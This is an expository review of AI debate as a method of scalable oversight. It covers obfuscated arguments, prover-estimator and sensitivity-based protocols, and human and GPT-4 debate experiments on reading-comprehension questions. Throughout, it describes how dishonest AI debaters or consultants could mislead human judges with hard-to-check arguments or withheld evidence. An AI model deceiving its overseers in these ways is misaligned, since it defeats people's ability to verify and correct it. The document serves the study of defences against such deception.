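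Suppose the question is whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors apart from itself. Bob, who is honest, says it does. He runs a standard test, which shows the number is not prime, and supports the test with a two-step proof: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test is reliable.

Alice says that it has none. If it had factors, one would be smaller than its square root, so she only needs to rule out factors up to there. She picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none between X and the square root. She chooses X so that the two claims seem equally likely to be false. Bob knows that one of them is false, but he can't tell which. If he could tell every time Alice divided the range, about 1,000 rounds of halving would lead him to the factor, which neither of them is able to find.

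*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that Alice could also divide the range into many intervals at once and claim that none contains a factor. Nearly all of her claims would be true, and Bob would have to go through the intervals one by one.

Alice can object to Bob's proof just as he objects to her argument, by saying that one of the steps is wrong but she doesn't know which. Any step the judge examines will be correct if it comes from Bob's proof, and almost certainly correct if it comes from Alice's argument.

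Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular question would defeat a real debate. Bob might persuade the judge that checking his proof is far easier than factoring the number. Alice's failure to find a mistake would then be evidence for his proof, but Bob's failure to find a factor would not be evidence for her argument. The designers of a debate could also forbid arguments that depend on such problems.

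### Do honest arguments look different?

These replies work because Alice's argument is visibly different from Bob's. If honest arguments were always recognisable, judges could learn to dismiss the obfuscated ones. Barnes and Christiano looked in their physics debates for features that reliably distinguished the two, and found none.

An obfuscated argument does not reflect how anyone came to believe its conclusion, and an honest debater's argument may not either. For example, a physicist may reach an answer through instincts and shortcuts that a layperson cannot follow. In a debate, the physicist has to justify the shortcuts or build a longer argument without them.

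Obfuscated arguments are long, and a mistake in any of many places can invalidate them. To see whether honest arguments differ, Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments as trees, in which each claim branches into the subclaims that support it. One tree had about 30 claims when it was less than half finished. The other, about icebergs, had more than 20, although only one branch had reached a claim that needed no further support.

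The unfinished trees were also hard to judge. In the first, the widest disagreement over a final claim was between near certainty and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to expect of a judge. In the iceberg tree, they expected that the honest debater would lose if the debate ended at one particular claim, and would need to rebuild that part of the argument.

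They compared these with obfuscated arguments about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. At the early branches of those argument trees, it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it except to check every claim. The comparison is good evidence that honest and obfuscated arguments can have the same structure. It is weaker evidence that the flaws can't be found, because a patient person can check a few dozen claims. The danger comes from arguments with the same structure but many more steps.

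A reader of *Debate update* suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument was suspicious in this way. The researchers agreed that this was the obvious next step but doubted it would be enough, because the grounds for suspicion may be just as hard to defend. Barnes gave Filan an example. Someone who has solved many mechanics problems may find it odd that a debater avoids a simple argument about energy in favour of a complicated one about forces, but the judge does not share that experience. Barnes would have no such instinct in quantum physics, and so could not say what a reasonable argument there looks like.

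A comment on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* offers the more hopeful conjecture that obfuscation is difficult in some subjects. A successful obfuscated argument has to spread the chance of error thinly over many steps. This is easy with prime factors, but in other subjects a lie spread over that many steps might soon contradict itself. If researchers could identify those subjects, judges could trust long arguments in them.

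### How much the human debates establish

Barnes told Filan that the team "haven't robustly experimentally shown" that dishonest debaters can do this. They had written some obfuscated arguments, looked them over, and concluded that a debater could get good at producing them with practice. When a reader asked whether they had tested the arguments on other experts, the answer was "not systematically." The two reports name eleven participants besides the main researchers, and some of the debaters also helped think through the problems. In the Bernoulli case, the person who failed to refute the argument was also the person making it.

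Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, put the finding more strongly. They say that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the human debates and infer that debaters may be drawn towards it in some settings. The Bernoulli argument fits this description because it came up during a debate, but the published trees were meant to show what an obfuscated argument looks like.

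A few cases are enough to show that the problem can occur outside number theory, in ordinary language and on questions with clear answers. They cannot show how often it would decide a debate, or whether AI systems would learn to exploit it. The failures are still informative because the judges lacked understanding rather than access to a document, the rules forced each dispute to narrow, and the dishonest debaters were trying hard to win. Most later experiments were not designed to detect obfuscated arguments, so the absence of the problem from their results does little to weaken the finding.

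### What limited debaters can prove

Obfuscated arguments violate the condition that the honest debater has enough computing power to find the flaw. Bob would win with unlimited power by factoring RSA-2048 and pointing to the interval that contained the factor, but with limited power he can lose to an opponent no more capable than he is.

The safeguards that Irving and colleagues proposed do not help here. Using the same model on both sides fails because Alice does not need to be cleverer than Bob. If Bob can read her internal computations, he may learn that she disbelieves her conclusion, but he cannot find the flaw there because she does not know where it is. If the judge rejected any long argument once an opponent alleged a hidden mistake, obfuscated arguments would fail, but so would every honest argument of the same length and fragility.

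Barnes and Christiano concluded that when the honest debater's computing power is limited, people can trust essentially only the conclusions that the same amount of computing power could verify. In their analogy to complexity classes, if the debaters are limited to P, the trustworthy conclusions are limited to MA, well short of the PSPACE or NEXP of the theorems. The reason is that if debaters cannot be counted on to find a rare flaw in a vast argument, a trustworthy argument has to be short enough to check in full, or robust enough that a false version would contain many errors. In either case, one side can write out the argument and a checker can read it all or test random parts, as Arthur does with Merlin's proof in MA.

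This takes away much of debate's appeal. The theorems suggested that a judge could trust an enormous argument after following one path through it. Barnes and Christiano point out that if the debaters have to be able to check the whole argument anyway, developers could have both sides write out their proofs and check them with a model trained to imitate a human checker. Debate might still let people verify arguments too large for them to understand unaided, but those arguments might have to be small compared with the computation used to train the debaters.

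The limit matters because people and AI systems often know more than they can prove step by step. An expert may be justified in being 90% sure of an answer but unable to write, in a reasonable time, an argument for that confidence that a layperson could fully check. Barnes gave Filan the similar example of a model that relies on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout the training data. In principle, a debater could state how well the rule did on each half of the data, and the opponent could dispute one half, then a quarter, until a single example remained, but neither debater would in practice have kept the record this requires.

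At the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano had no fix for the problem. They saw two ways forward. One was to find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably locate flaws. The other was to find grounds for trusting what models learn from data without a debate over each case. Theorists who kept working on debate have mostly pursued the first, and have changed the rules so that an honest debater can sometimes win without finding the flaw.

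## Protocols designed to withstand obfuscation

Proving that a set of debate rules works requires a mathematical model of the judge. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) treat human judgment as an oracle, the complexity-theory term for a black box that answers questions. A program can get the answer to a yes-or-no question in one step, but it cannot see how the oracle works. Later protocols use the same model.

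### Human judgment as an oracle

Suppose a researcher asks an AI system whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher tells it to find the relevant studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomized trials that measured exam performance after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. These instructions work like a program in which some steps are ordinary computation and others, such as deciding whether a study has a clear flaw, are queries to the oracle. If people answered every query, one review might take thousands of human judgments.

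Each oracle query by the judge requires asking a real person, while a debater answers its own queries by using what it learned in training to predict what a person would say. The theorems count only the judge's queries as human effort. They assume that debaters can predict human judgments accurately, but not that debaters report their predictions honestly.

Treating human judgment as a black box rules out some powerful methods. By the theorem IP = PSPACE, a single untrusted prover, with no second debater, can convince a polynomial-time checker of the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. But the proof relies on having the code of the computation, and nobody has the code of human judgment. The 2018 debate theorem still holds for computations that query a black box, while IP = PSPACE does not. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give this difference as the reason theorists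 turned to debate.

The oracle model also makes one of the theorem's conditions true by definition. The correct answer to a basic question is whatever the oracle answers, so the judge cannot be wrong about the step where the debate ends.

### Doubly-efficient debate

The simplest protocol in the 2023 paper resembles the debate about a circuit of gates, except that some gates are human judgments. Alice again writes out every step, including her predictions of what people would say, and Bob points to one he says is wrong. The judge then checks that step, asking a person at most one question. In the caffeine review, Bob might point to Alice's decision to drop a particular study.

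Alice cannot hide a flaw from Bob in such an argument, because each step is small enough to check by itself. Bob can compare the steps in order with his own predictions and stop at the first error. If the computation takes T steps, the honest debater needs at most a fixed multiple of T log T steps. For a million-step computation, T log T is about 20 million. The honest debater wins even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. The protocol is called doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

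People often disagree about whether a study is flawed, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider an oracle whose answers are random, as if each query went to a different person. Alice then has to state a probability. If she says three-quarters of people would find a flaw and Bob objects, the judge polls a sample of people and sides with Alice if the result is close enough to three-quarters. If Bob doesn't object, the debaters jointly generate a random number, which neither can rig, to decide which answer the computation continues with.

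This version works well only if small errors in the probabilities have small effects on the result. Specifically, when every probability shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than K times δ, for some modest number K. In the conference version, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) compare two statistics from a yes-or-no survey. The average hardly moves if a few people change their answers, but a single changed answer switches the number of yeses between odd and even, so K is large for the second statistic.

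The number of people the judge has to ask grows with K² but not with the length of the computation. Still, with K equal to 1 and the constants printed in the paper, the judge would need about 20 million responses to settle one disputed step. The proof gives little indication of how many responses a practical version would need.

Alice can also supply the plan herself by proposing a solution with an argument for it. The debate is then about whether a person who checked the whole argument would accept it. The protocol therefore covers problems in NP and MA, with human judgment added as an oracle. Barnes and Christiano thought this was about as far as people could trust debaters with limited computing power. The protocol needs only a few human judgments, but somebody still has to write out the complete argument in steps that a person could check.

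The complete argument may be too long to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a model that has learned a fast shortcut from its training data, while the argument a person could check is about as long as the training data. Recursion would reduce how much has to be written. Suppose Alice's own reasoning has 1,000 steps, each of which she could expand into 1,000 steps that a person could check. The full argument has a million steps, but if Bob first picks one of her steps and she expands only that one, she writes 2,000. However, Bob may be unable to evaluate the steps he has to choose among, and Alice can then use an obfuscated argument again.

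One attempted repair let Bob test whether Alice can answer the kind of question her argument relies on. In the factoring example, Bob can multiply two primes he has chosen and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. He knows the answer, so he can catch her if she bluffs. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* acknowledges that for some problems Bob cannot construct a test question with a known answer that looks like the real ones. A reader pointed out that the copy could also say "I don't know." That would count against Alice only if the test question were as hard as the original, and the researchers did not know how to make that comparison precise.

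### Prover-estimator debate

Under the earlier recursive rules, Bob loses to an obfuscated argument because he has to say where the flaw is. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues shift that burden to Alice. She is the prover, and Bob is the estimator. The debate proceeds as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
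2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. Alice picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right, and splits that subclaim in turn.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, human judgment settles the last subclaim.

Alice earns a small reward at the start if her answer agrees with Bob's estimate. Each later round compares Bob's probability for the current claim with the one implied by his probabilities for its subclaims. Alice gains if the two differ in the direction she predicted and loses if they differ in the other direction. The last round is scored the same way, but compares Bob's probability with the human judgment. The stakes rise each round, so one late success can outweigh earlier losses.

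Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob doesn't have to find the false one. He can say that one of the ten is false, each with equal probability. This gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and implies that the main claim is false, as he has said from the start. Alice now has to find an error in his probabilities. If she picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so her expected gain is zero. If she says that 90% is too high, the gains and losses are swapped and her expected gain is still zero.

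Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare judging an obfuscated argument to reviewing a program whose author has put all the logic into one large function. The reviewer can be fairly sure that the program contains bugs without being able to point to any. Under the new rules, the reviewer can object on that suspicion alone, and the author has to provide enough tests to overcome it.

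Theorists want such a protocol to have **completeness**, meaning that an honest prover with a true answer can defend it against any opponent, and **soundness**, meaning that an honest opponent can prevent a prover from gaining by a false answer. Under the soundness theorem for prover-estimator debate, for every strategy the prover, Alice, might use, the estimator, Bob, has a strategy that keeps her average reward close to what her correct answers earn. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, but the amount is bounded in terms of hers. The theorem holds even if neither of them can evaluate her subclaims.

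The bound on Bob's computing power grows exponentially with q, the number of subclaims in each split. It contains the factor 2^(3q), so each additional subclaim multiplies it by at least eight, and with ten subclaims the factor is about a billion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that q is a small constant. Their proof also constructs Bob's strategy using the correct answers to the subclaims, which nobody has. It shows that a good strategy of limited size exists, but not that training would find it.

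### Why the prover needs a stable argument

Bob's reply to the obfuscated argument works equally well against some honest ones. Suppose Alice defends a true claim with a proof of 100 steps, all correct. Bob says that exactly one step is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the wrong one, so he gives every step a 99% chance of being correct. His probabilities are consistent, and each is only one percentage point too low. Alice can challenge any of them, but she gains just 0.01. The 2020 researchers had found that long sound arguments and long flawed ones can look alike, and prover-estimator debate protects the judge by letting Bob defeat both.

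Alice can win if her argument is stable, meaning that its conclusion does not depend on small errors in its subclaims. Formally, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument. The 100-step proof has ρ = 100, since a 1% chance of error in each step can be enough to make the conclusion certainly wrong.

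In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, two-thirds of studies support a drug. To overturn the majority, Bob has to cast doubt on a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones. If he spreads the doubt evenly, he must take about 25 percentage points off each favourable study, so ρ is 4. Alice can then earn a substantial reward by pointing to any of them.

The rules fix ρ in advance and set the stakes accordingly. With ρ = 4 and a single round of splitting, an honest Alice earns 0.0625 against an honest Bob. Her reward rises to about 0.25 if Bob lies about the drug studies, which leaves him worse off, but falls to 0.01 if he lies about the 100-step proof, which leaves him better off. Setting ρ to 100 would also deter him from lying about the proof, but an honest Alice's guaranteed reward would fall to 0.0001, and the training signal would nearly vanish.

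In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a version of the paper that corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the earlier definition of stability. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, Barnes had read the 2025 definition as requiring the error in a claim to be smaller than the largest error among its subclaims. The corrected definition lets errors grow by a factor of ρ at each level, and the guarantees now depend on ρ. With d rounds of splitting, an honest prover with a stable argument is guaranteed an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1).

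The prover must also be able to answer every subclaim in her argument correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues include this condition in a further theorem about what training should produce. For three rounds with ρ = 4, the theorem guarantees more than 95% correct answers if each condition, stable arguments and answerable subclaims, holds on all but one question in 25,600. If the conditions fail more often, the soundness theorem still limits what Alice can gain by lying. Developers could detect the failure because her average reward would stay below a known threshold.

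These guarantees hold on average over many questions, so the protocol may reward a wrong answer to a particular one. They also describe a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. Alice commits first because the strategy that works well for Bob depends on hers. To approximate this in training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

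It is unknown how many true claims have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving report a proof that Alice can construct one whenever there is enough independent evidence, by taking a majority vote over many pieces of it. The protocol does not check that the evidence is independent, and if the pieces share a hidden flaw, the vote makes a bad argument look strong. Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, because the definition of a stable argument excludes any proof that needs all its steps to be correct. Barnes also acknowledged that the honest debaters in the human experiments might have built more stable arguments by relying more on independent lines of evidence.

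### Rejecting sensitive arguments outright

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. A rule agreed beforehand, such as majority vote, combines her answers into a conclusion. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and Alice must defend it in the next round. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge checks the remaining subclaim.

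Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on a topic support a certain statistical assumption. She says that 66 do and 33 do not. If her claim is false, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so she has mislabelled at least 17 of the 66. Even if Bob has read none of the papers, he can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, about one in four, of choosing a mislabelled one.

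If Alice instead claims a bare majority of 50 papers, which a single mislabelled paper can reverse, a random pick might have only a 2% chance of exposing her. Under the new rules, Bob can win without relying on that pick by showing that her argument is too sensitive to a single error.

Li and colleagues use a measure called fractional block sensitivity. Bob gives each subclaim a weight so that any set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight of all the subclaims. With 66 papers, he can give each a weight of 1/17, because at least 17 must be wrong to reverse the majority, so the total is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 papers, each needs a weight of 1, so the total is 50. When Bob picks subclaims in proportion to their weights, his chance of hitting an error is at least 1 divided by the sensitivity. This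 number is the ρ in the corrected definition of stability.

The probability of catching a false claim in a debate with several rounds is the product of the probabilities for each round. If Alice splits her claim into 99 subclaims, then splits one of those into 99, and repeats this once more, the full argument has 99³, or 970,299, basic claims. With a sensitivity limit of 4, a single debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/4³, or 1 in 64. An honest Alice with a stable argument never loses, so one loss is enough to reject her claim. About 190 debates would therefore expose a false claim with 95% probability, whereas checking every basic claim would take 970,299 checks.

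Alice can't avoid the limit by splitting a fragile argument into smaller pieces. A proof of 1,024 steps has a sensitivity of 1,024 if she presents it all at once. If she repeatedly halves it instead, each split has a sensitivity of only 2 and passes Bob's check. But she needs ten rounds to get down to single steps, so Bob's chance of reaching the flaw is 1/2¹⁰, or again 1 in 1,024.

This protocol makes honesty a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the other player does. An honest Alice follows the same plan against every Bob. Bob's instructions for choosing subclaims do not depend on how Alice plays, whereas in prover-estimator debate he has to adapt to her. The new guarantee also holds for each question separately, rather than on average. Li and colleagues therefore expect training to be more stable, though they report no training runs.

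### The cost of treating judgment as a black box

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better on such arguments if it can only query human judgment. This holds even if Bob is honest and works with the judge, and both can see the whole tree of subclaims. Suppose the tree has d levels, every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and all the basic questions are different. Bob and the judge together then need at least 0.8 × ρ^d queries to be right at least 90% of the time. For ρ = 4 and three levels, they need at least 52 queries.

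The reason is that a checker who makes fewer queries must usually miss some set of basic claims that could reverse the answer. Alice's argument looks the same to that checker whether those claims are true or false. The bound also counts Bob's predictions of what people would say, so it is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, in which the judge makes only one query. On the tree of papers, doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgment, but Bob might have to evaluate all 970,299 basic claims to find the error.

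A better protocol would therefore need to use some knowledge of how human judgment works. Chen and colleagues have a result of this kind for simpler oracles. If the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, a simple algebraic function, a single AI system can prove the result of a computation to a checker who queries the oracle once. They suggest that a database could be encoded as such a polynomial. Li and colleagues think it implausible that the algebraic methods behind IP = PSPACE could be adapted to human judgment, since that would more or less require reading the code of human judgment.

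Chen and colleagues also challenge the need for debate when arguments are stable, objecting that it requires two equally able systems, one of them truthful. For computations whose result stays the same when a small share of the oracle's answers are wrong, they construct proofs that need only one AI system and a checker who makes spot checks. If 5% of the answers can be wrong without changing the result, the checker makes on the order of 20 checks. Unlike the protocol of Li and colleagues, this one needs a complete description of the computation at the start, so Alice can't decide how to break down a claim as she goes.

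A single prover cannot do the same for fragile computations. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient method of this kind works for all computations with an oracle, since the result may depend on every oracle answer. Doubly-efficient debate can handle such a computation if the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, because Bob finds the error for the judge. An opponent therefore helps most clearly with fragile arguments that the debaters are able to write out in full.

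### What the protocols still exclude

A true claim with only long, fragile arguments fails under both of the newer protocols, even if both debaters know it is true. So a rejection is weak evidence that an answer is false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that most questions fall into two groups. Mathematical proofs depend on every step, but a computer can check them in a formal language such as Lean. Empirical claims usually rest on many pieces of evidence, and debate could handle such claims. Barnes mentions a case that may fit neither group, a model that has learned to translate a language without ever seeing translations. It may translate a sentence correctly without having any compact argument for the translation.

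Debaters of unequal ability are a problem mainly for prover-estimator debate. When a reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, Irving replied that the protocol relies on the 2018 safeguard of using the same model, or similar ones, for both sides. The other two protocols can, in theory, handle a dishonest debater who is stronger than the honest one. But doubly-efficient debate requires an honest Bob to predict human judgment at every step, and the sensitivity-based protocol requires him to understand how the subclaims support the conclusion.

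None of the three protocols corrects a judge's systematic errors. Random disagreement between people is manageable, and a stable argument can survive a few scattered mistakes. But if judges all wrongly trust a statistical method that 17 of the 66 papers use, they could accept a false majority however carefully Bob samples. Another reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary imagined judges who always find gloomy claims improbable. Because Alice chooses and words the subclaims, she could then force Bob to contradict either the judge or himself. Irving agreed that such biases can defeat the method before the debate begins, because the answer people would reach by checking everything would already be wrong.

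## Debates about evidence the judge cannot see

While theorists were changing the rules to cope with obfuscated arguments, most experimenters studied a simpler situation, in which the debaters can see evidence that the judge can't. The earliest experiments used pictures, and later ones used science fiction stories. Some found large gains in judge accuracy, and others found none.

### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

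In 2018, Irving and colleagues staged debates about small images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. Each debater looks at the image and names a digit. They then take turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge, an image classifier, has seen six. The judge then decides which debater's digit fits the pixels better. The debaters can't lie about a pixel, but the dishonest one can pick pixels that mislead.

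Before the debates, Irving and colleagues trained the judge on randomly chosen pixels from the lit parts of images. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 48.2% with four. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of images with six pixels and 85.2% with four. The test was demanding because the dishonest debater tried all nine wrong digits on each image and needed only one to succeed.

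The results depended on making the debaters name their digits in advance. When the dishonest debater did not have to name one and won if the judge chose any wrong digit, the honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Irving and colleagues connect this with the theory, in which a debate can be short because each side has committed to a claim.

The debaters were search programs. Before each move, they tried 10,000 continuations and checked how the judge would respond, so they probably came closer to optimal play than the debaters in any of the language experiments described below. In most of their successful lies, they claimed that another digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to a rule that let debaters reveal only lit pixels. Without that rule, an honest debater could have disproved an 8 by showing a dark pixel where an 8 would have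 a stroke.

The experiment shows that competition can select informative evidence even when one side is trying to mislead, but it involves no reasoning because the debaters only point at pixels. The judge was weak because it saw only six pixels, and an ordinary classifier that sees a whole MNIST image makes very few mistakes. According to *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), Kovařík went on to use debate to train an image classifier. Experimenters interested in language needed a different source of hidden evidence.

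### Two studies that found no gain

Most of these experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. *QuALITY* (2021) explains that the questions were meant to require more than skimming or searching for a keyword. Five people were given 45 seconds with each text, and a question was labelled hard if most of them got it wrong. About half of the questions are hard by this standard, according to *SCROLLS* (2022), which describes a larger collection of long-text tests. Readers with unlimited time answer 89% of the hard ones correctly.

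Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers to QuALITY questions. Each argument could have up to 500 characters and came with one to three excerpts from the story. Writers earned money each time a judge chose the answer they had defended, 10 cents if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds with the full story. They saw the story alone, with the excerpts, or with both the excerpts and the arguments.

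Judges answered more accurately with the excerpts, but adding the arguments did not help. On the largest group of questions, they were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the excerpts and 71.7% with both excerpts and arguments. Of the 91 workers who answered a survey, 21 said they had decided to ignore the arguments, often after being misled. Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments did not help because the two writers worked separately and neither responded to the other.

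Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this later the same year in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They paid ten writers to rebut the earlier arguments, kept the better half of a pool of 32 judges, and allowed five minutes per judgment instead of 90 seconds. Judges could also abstain. Those who read the arguments and rebuttals were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. Those who saw only the excerpts were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. When Parrish and colleagues raised the penalty for wrong answers, judges abstained more often and the gap in errors disappeared. None of the differences between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant.

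Poorly written arguments do not seem to explain the result. Members of the team rated a sample of the arguments more than 7 out of 10 on average, and at least 85% of the rebuttals responded directly to the argument they were meant to answer. The raters did notice that some questions, such as those about a story's mood, were open to real disagreement.

### Hiding the story

Michael and colleagues again used the QuALITY questions but did not give the judge the story. From February to August 2023, 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The judge could question the debaters after every round and decided when to stop. In nine debates out of ten, the judge began by assigning each answer a probability between 45% and 55%, so the question alone revealed little about which answer was correct.

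Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). Michael and colleagues estimated that even a perfect judge would have scored about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had faulty answer keys.

Judges in consultancies did worse than judges in debates, even though they saw more of the story (5.8% on average, against 3.5%) and had longer sessions (four rounds, against 2.7). In about half of the consultancies that ended in a mistake, a dishonest consultant had withheld the key passage and the judge's questions did not bring it out. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to quote that passage.

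Both methods look worse under the scoring rule. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who said "50%" at the start and stopped would score −1. The average was −0.89 for debates and −1.24 for consultancies, so by this measure the average consultancy was worse than no conversation. Confident mistakes account for much of these low averages, because a judge who gives the right answer only a 5% chance scores about −4.3.

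About two dozen debates ended in the wrong verdict. In 46% of them, the honest debater had missed important evidence, and in a third the judge had stopped too early, either after one round or immediately after changing sides. Michael and colleagues hoped that better debaters and more patient judges would avoid such errors. They also acknowledged that the dishonest debaters may have made mistakes too. These are much harder to spot, because that requires thinking of a better lie and guessing whether the judge would have believed it.

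They ran the same comparison with GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, in place of the human debaters and consultants. Human judges were correct in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did, and about a third of the text it quoted in debates had already been quoted. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when the GPT-4 consultant defended a wrong answer but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Consultancy is a weak method only if the consultant can deceive, so debate had less to improve on. The samples were also small enough that the experiment could have missed a true advantage for debate of about ten percentage points.

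The comparisons were not perfectly controlled. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in June 2023 and GPT-4 in July, and the group of debaters changed over those months.

### Selecting models for persuasiveness

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got much better results from model debaters a few months later. Their main experiments used GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the strongest models available. Each debater wrote up to 150 words per round for three rounds, while a consultant had 300 words per round. Software marked a quotation as verified if it matched the story word for word.

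In the final test, 21 people judged debates and consultancies on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy. On a separate batch of questions, people who saw no transcript scored 60%. GPT-4-Turbo, as the judge, scored 76% after a debate, 54% after a consultancy and 48% with no transcript. When it was given the story, it scored 92.5%.

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the debaters were. A debater wrote up to 16 versions of an argument, and another model, which had not seen the story, chose the one most likely to persuade the judge. This selection needs no answer key, since it rewards only persuasion. The researchers held a tournament among 20 debaters, made from several models with different amounts of selection. The more persuasive debaters had a larger advantage when defending the right answer, and judges of their debates were more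 accurate. With consultants, however, selection helped the dishonest ones more than the honest ones, and judge accuracy fell.

This result shows what happens as both sides try harder to win, which makes it better evidence than a comparison at one level of skill for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But choosing the best of 16 drafts is mild optimization compared with training debaters to win. The models' developers had also trained them to be honest, and debaters assigned a wrong answer sometimes conceded. Khan and colleagues chose the most tempting wrong answer for each question partly to prevent this. They call their result "weak evidence" about optimal play and leave open whether debate would work with deceptive models.

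Their debaters were clearly not optimal. Human judges got 12% of the debates wrong, and in two-thirds of those the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, often overlooking one that would have settled the debate. The model judge was biased toward longer arguments, and its verdict sometimes changed when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, so they ran every judgment in both orders.

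Human judges' confidence was a fairly good guide to their accuracy. When Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions and accuracy rose to 94%. Combining the verdicts of up to six judges on each question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to between 95% and 98%. Many of the errors therefore varied between judges or transcripts, so voting could reduce them.

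### Why some studies found a gain

| Study | Debaters | What the judge could read | Compared with | Accuracy: debate v. comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Hired writers | Whole story, 90 seconds | Excerpts without arguments | 71.7% v. 73.3% (largest group of questions) |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Hired writers | Whole story, 5 minutes | Excerpts without arguments | 72.2% v. 74.8% (mild penalty for errors) |
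| Michael and colleagues | People | Quotations only | Consultancy | 84% v. 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Quotations only | Consultancy | 78% v. 80% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | GPT-4-Turbo | Quotations only | Consultancy | 88% v. 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, model judge | GPT-4-Turbo | Quotations only | Consultancy | 76% v. 54% |

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they compared debate with different baselines. Parrish and colleagues compared it with a judge who already had the excerpts chosen by both sides, to test whether the debaters' arguments added anything to that evidence. In a consultancy, by contrast, the judge has no evidence from the other side. If the one-turn study had compared its full format with the story alone, it would have found a gain of one to five points, depending on the group of questions.

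Khan and colleagues found the same pattern when they removed either the arguments or the quotations from their debates. Their model judge was more accurate when debaters could only quote than when they could also argue, because free prose gave the dishonest side more room to mislead. It was least accurate when they could only argue. Of the 16 human judges surveyed, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations.

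Access to the story probably explains much of the remaining difference. Judges who can search the text are already right about 70% of the time, so a debate has less room to improve their accuracy. Michael and colleagues suspect that such judges also pay less attention to the debaters. The exact time limit seems not to matter, since Parrish and colleagues found almost no difference between 60, 90 and 120 seconds in a pilot.

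**Longer debates and questions from the judge** are less convincing explanations. Michael and colleagues expected both to help, and a quarter of the debates their judges got wrong had ended after a single round. But human judges in the later study were equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions, and model judges did best after one or two rounds.

The debaters' skill matters when the judge cannot see the text. Khan and colleagues tried two weaker debaters with human judges, and accuracy fell. But skill may not explain the disappointing GPT-4 debates of 2023. An early trial by Khan and colleagues also used GPT-4, without selecting for persuasiveness, and debate still beat consultancy. The model's instructions, the fixed number of rounds and the choice of questions all differed between the two studies, and no experiment has separated their effects.

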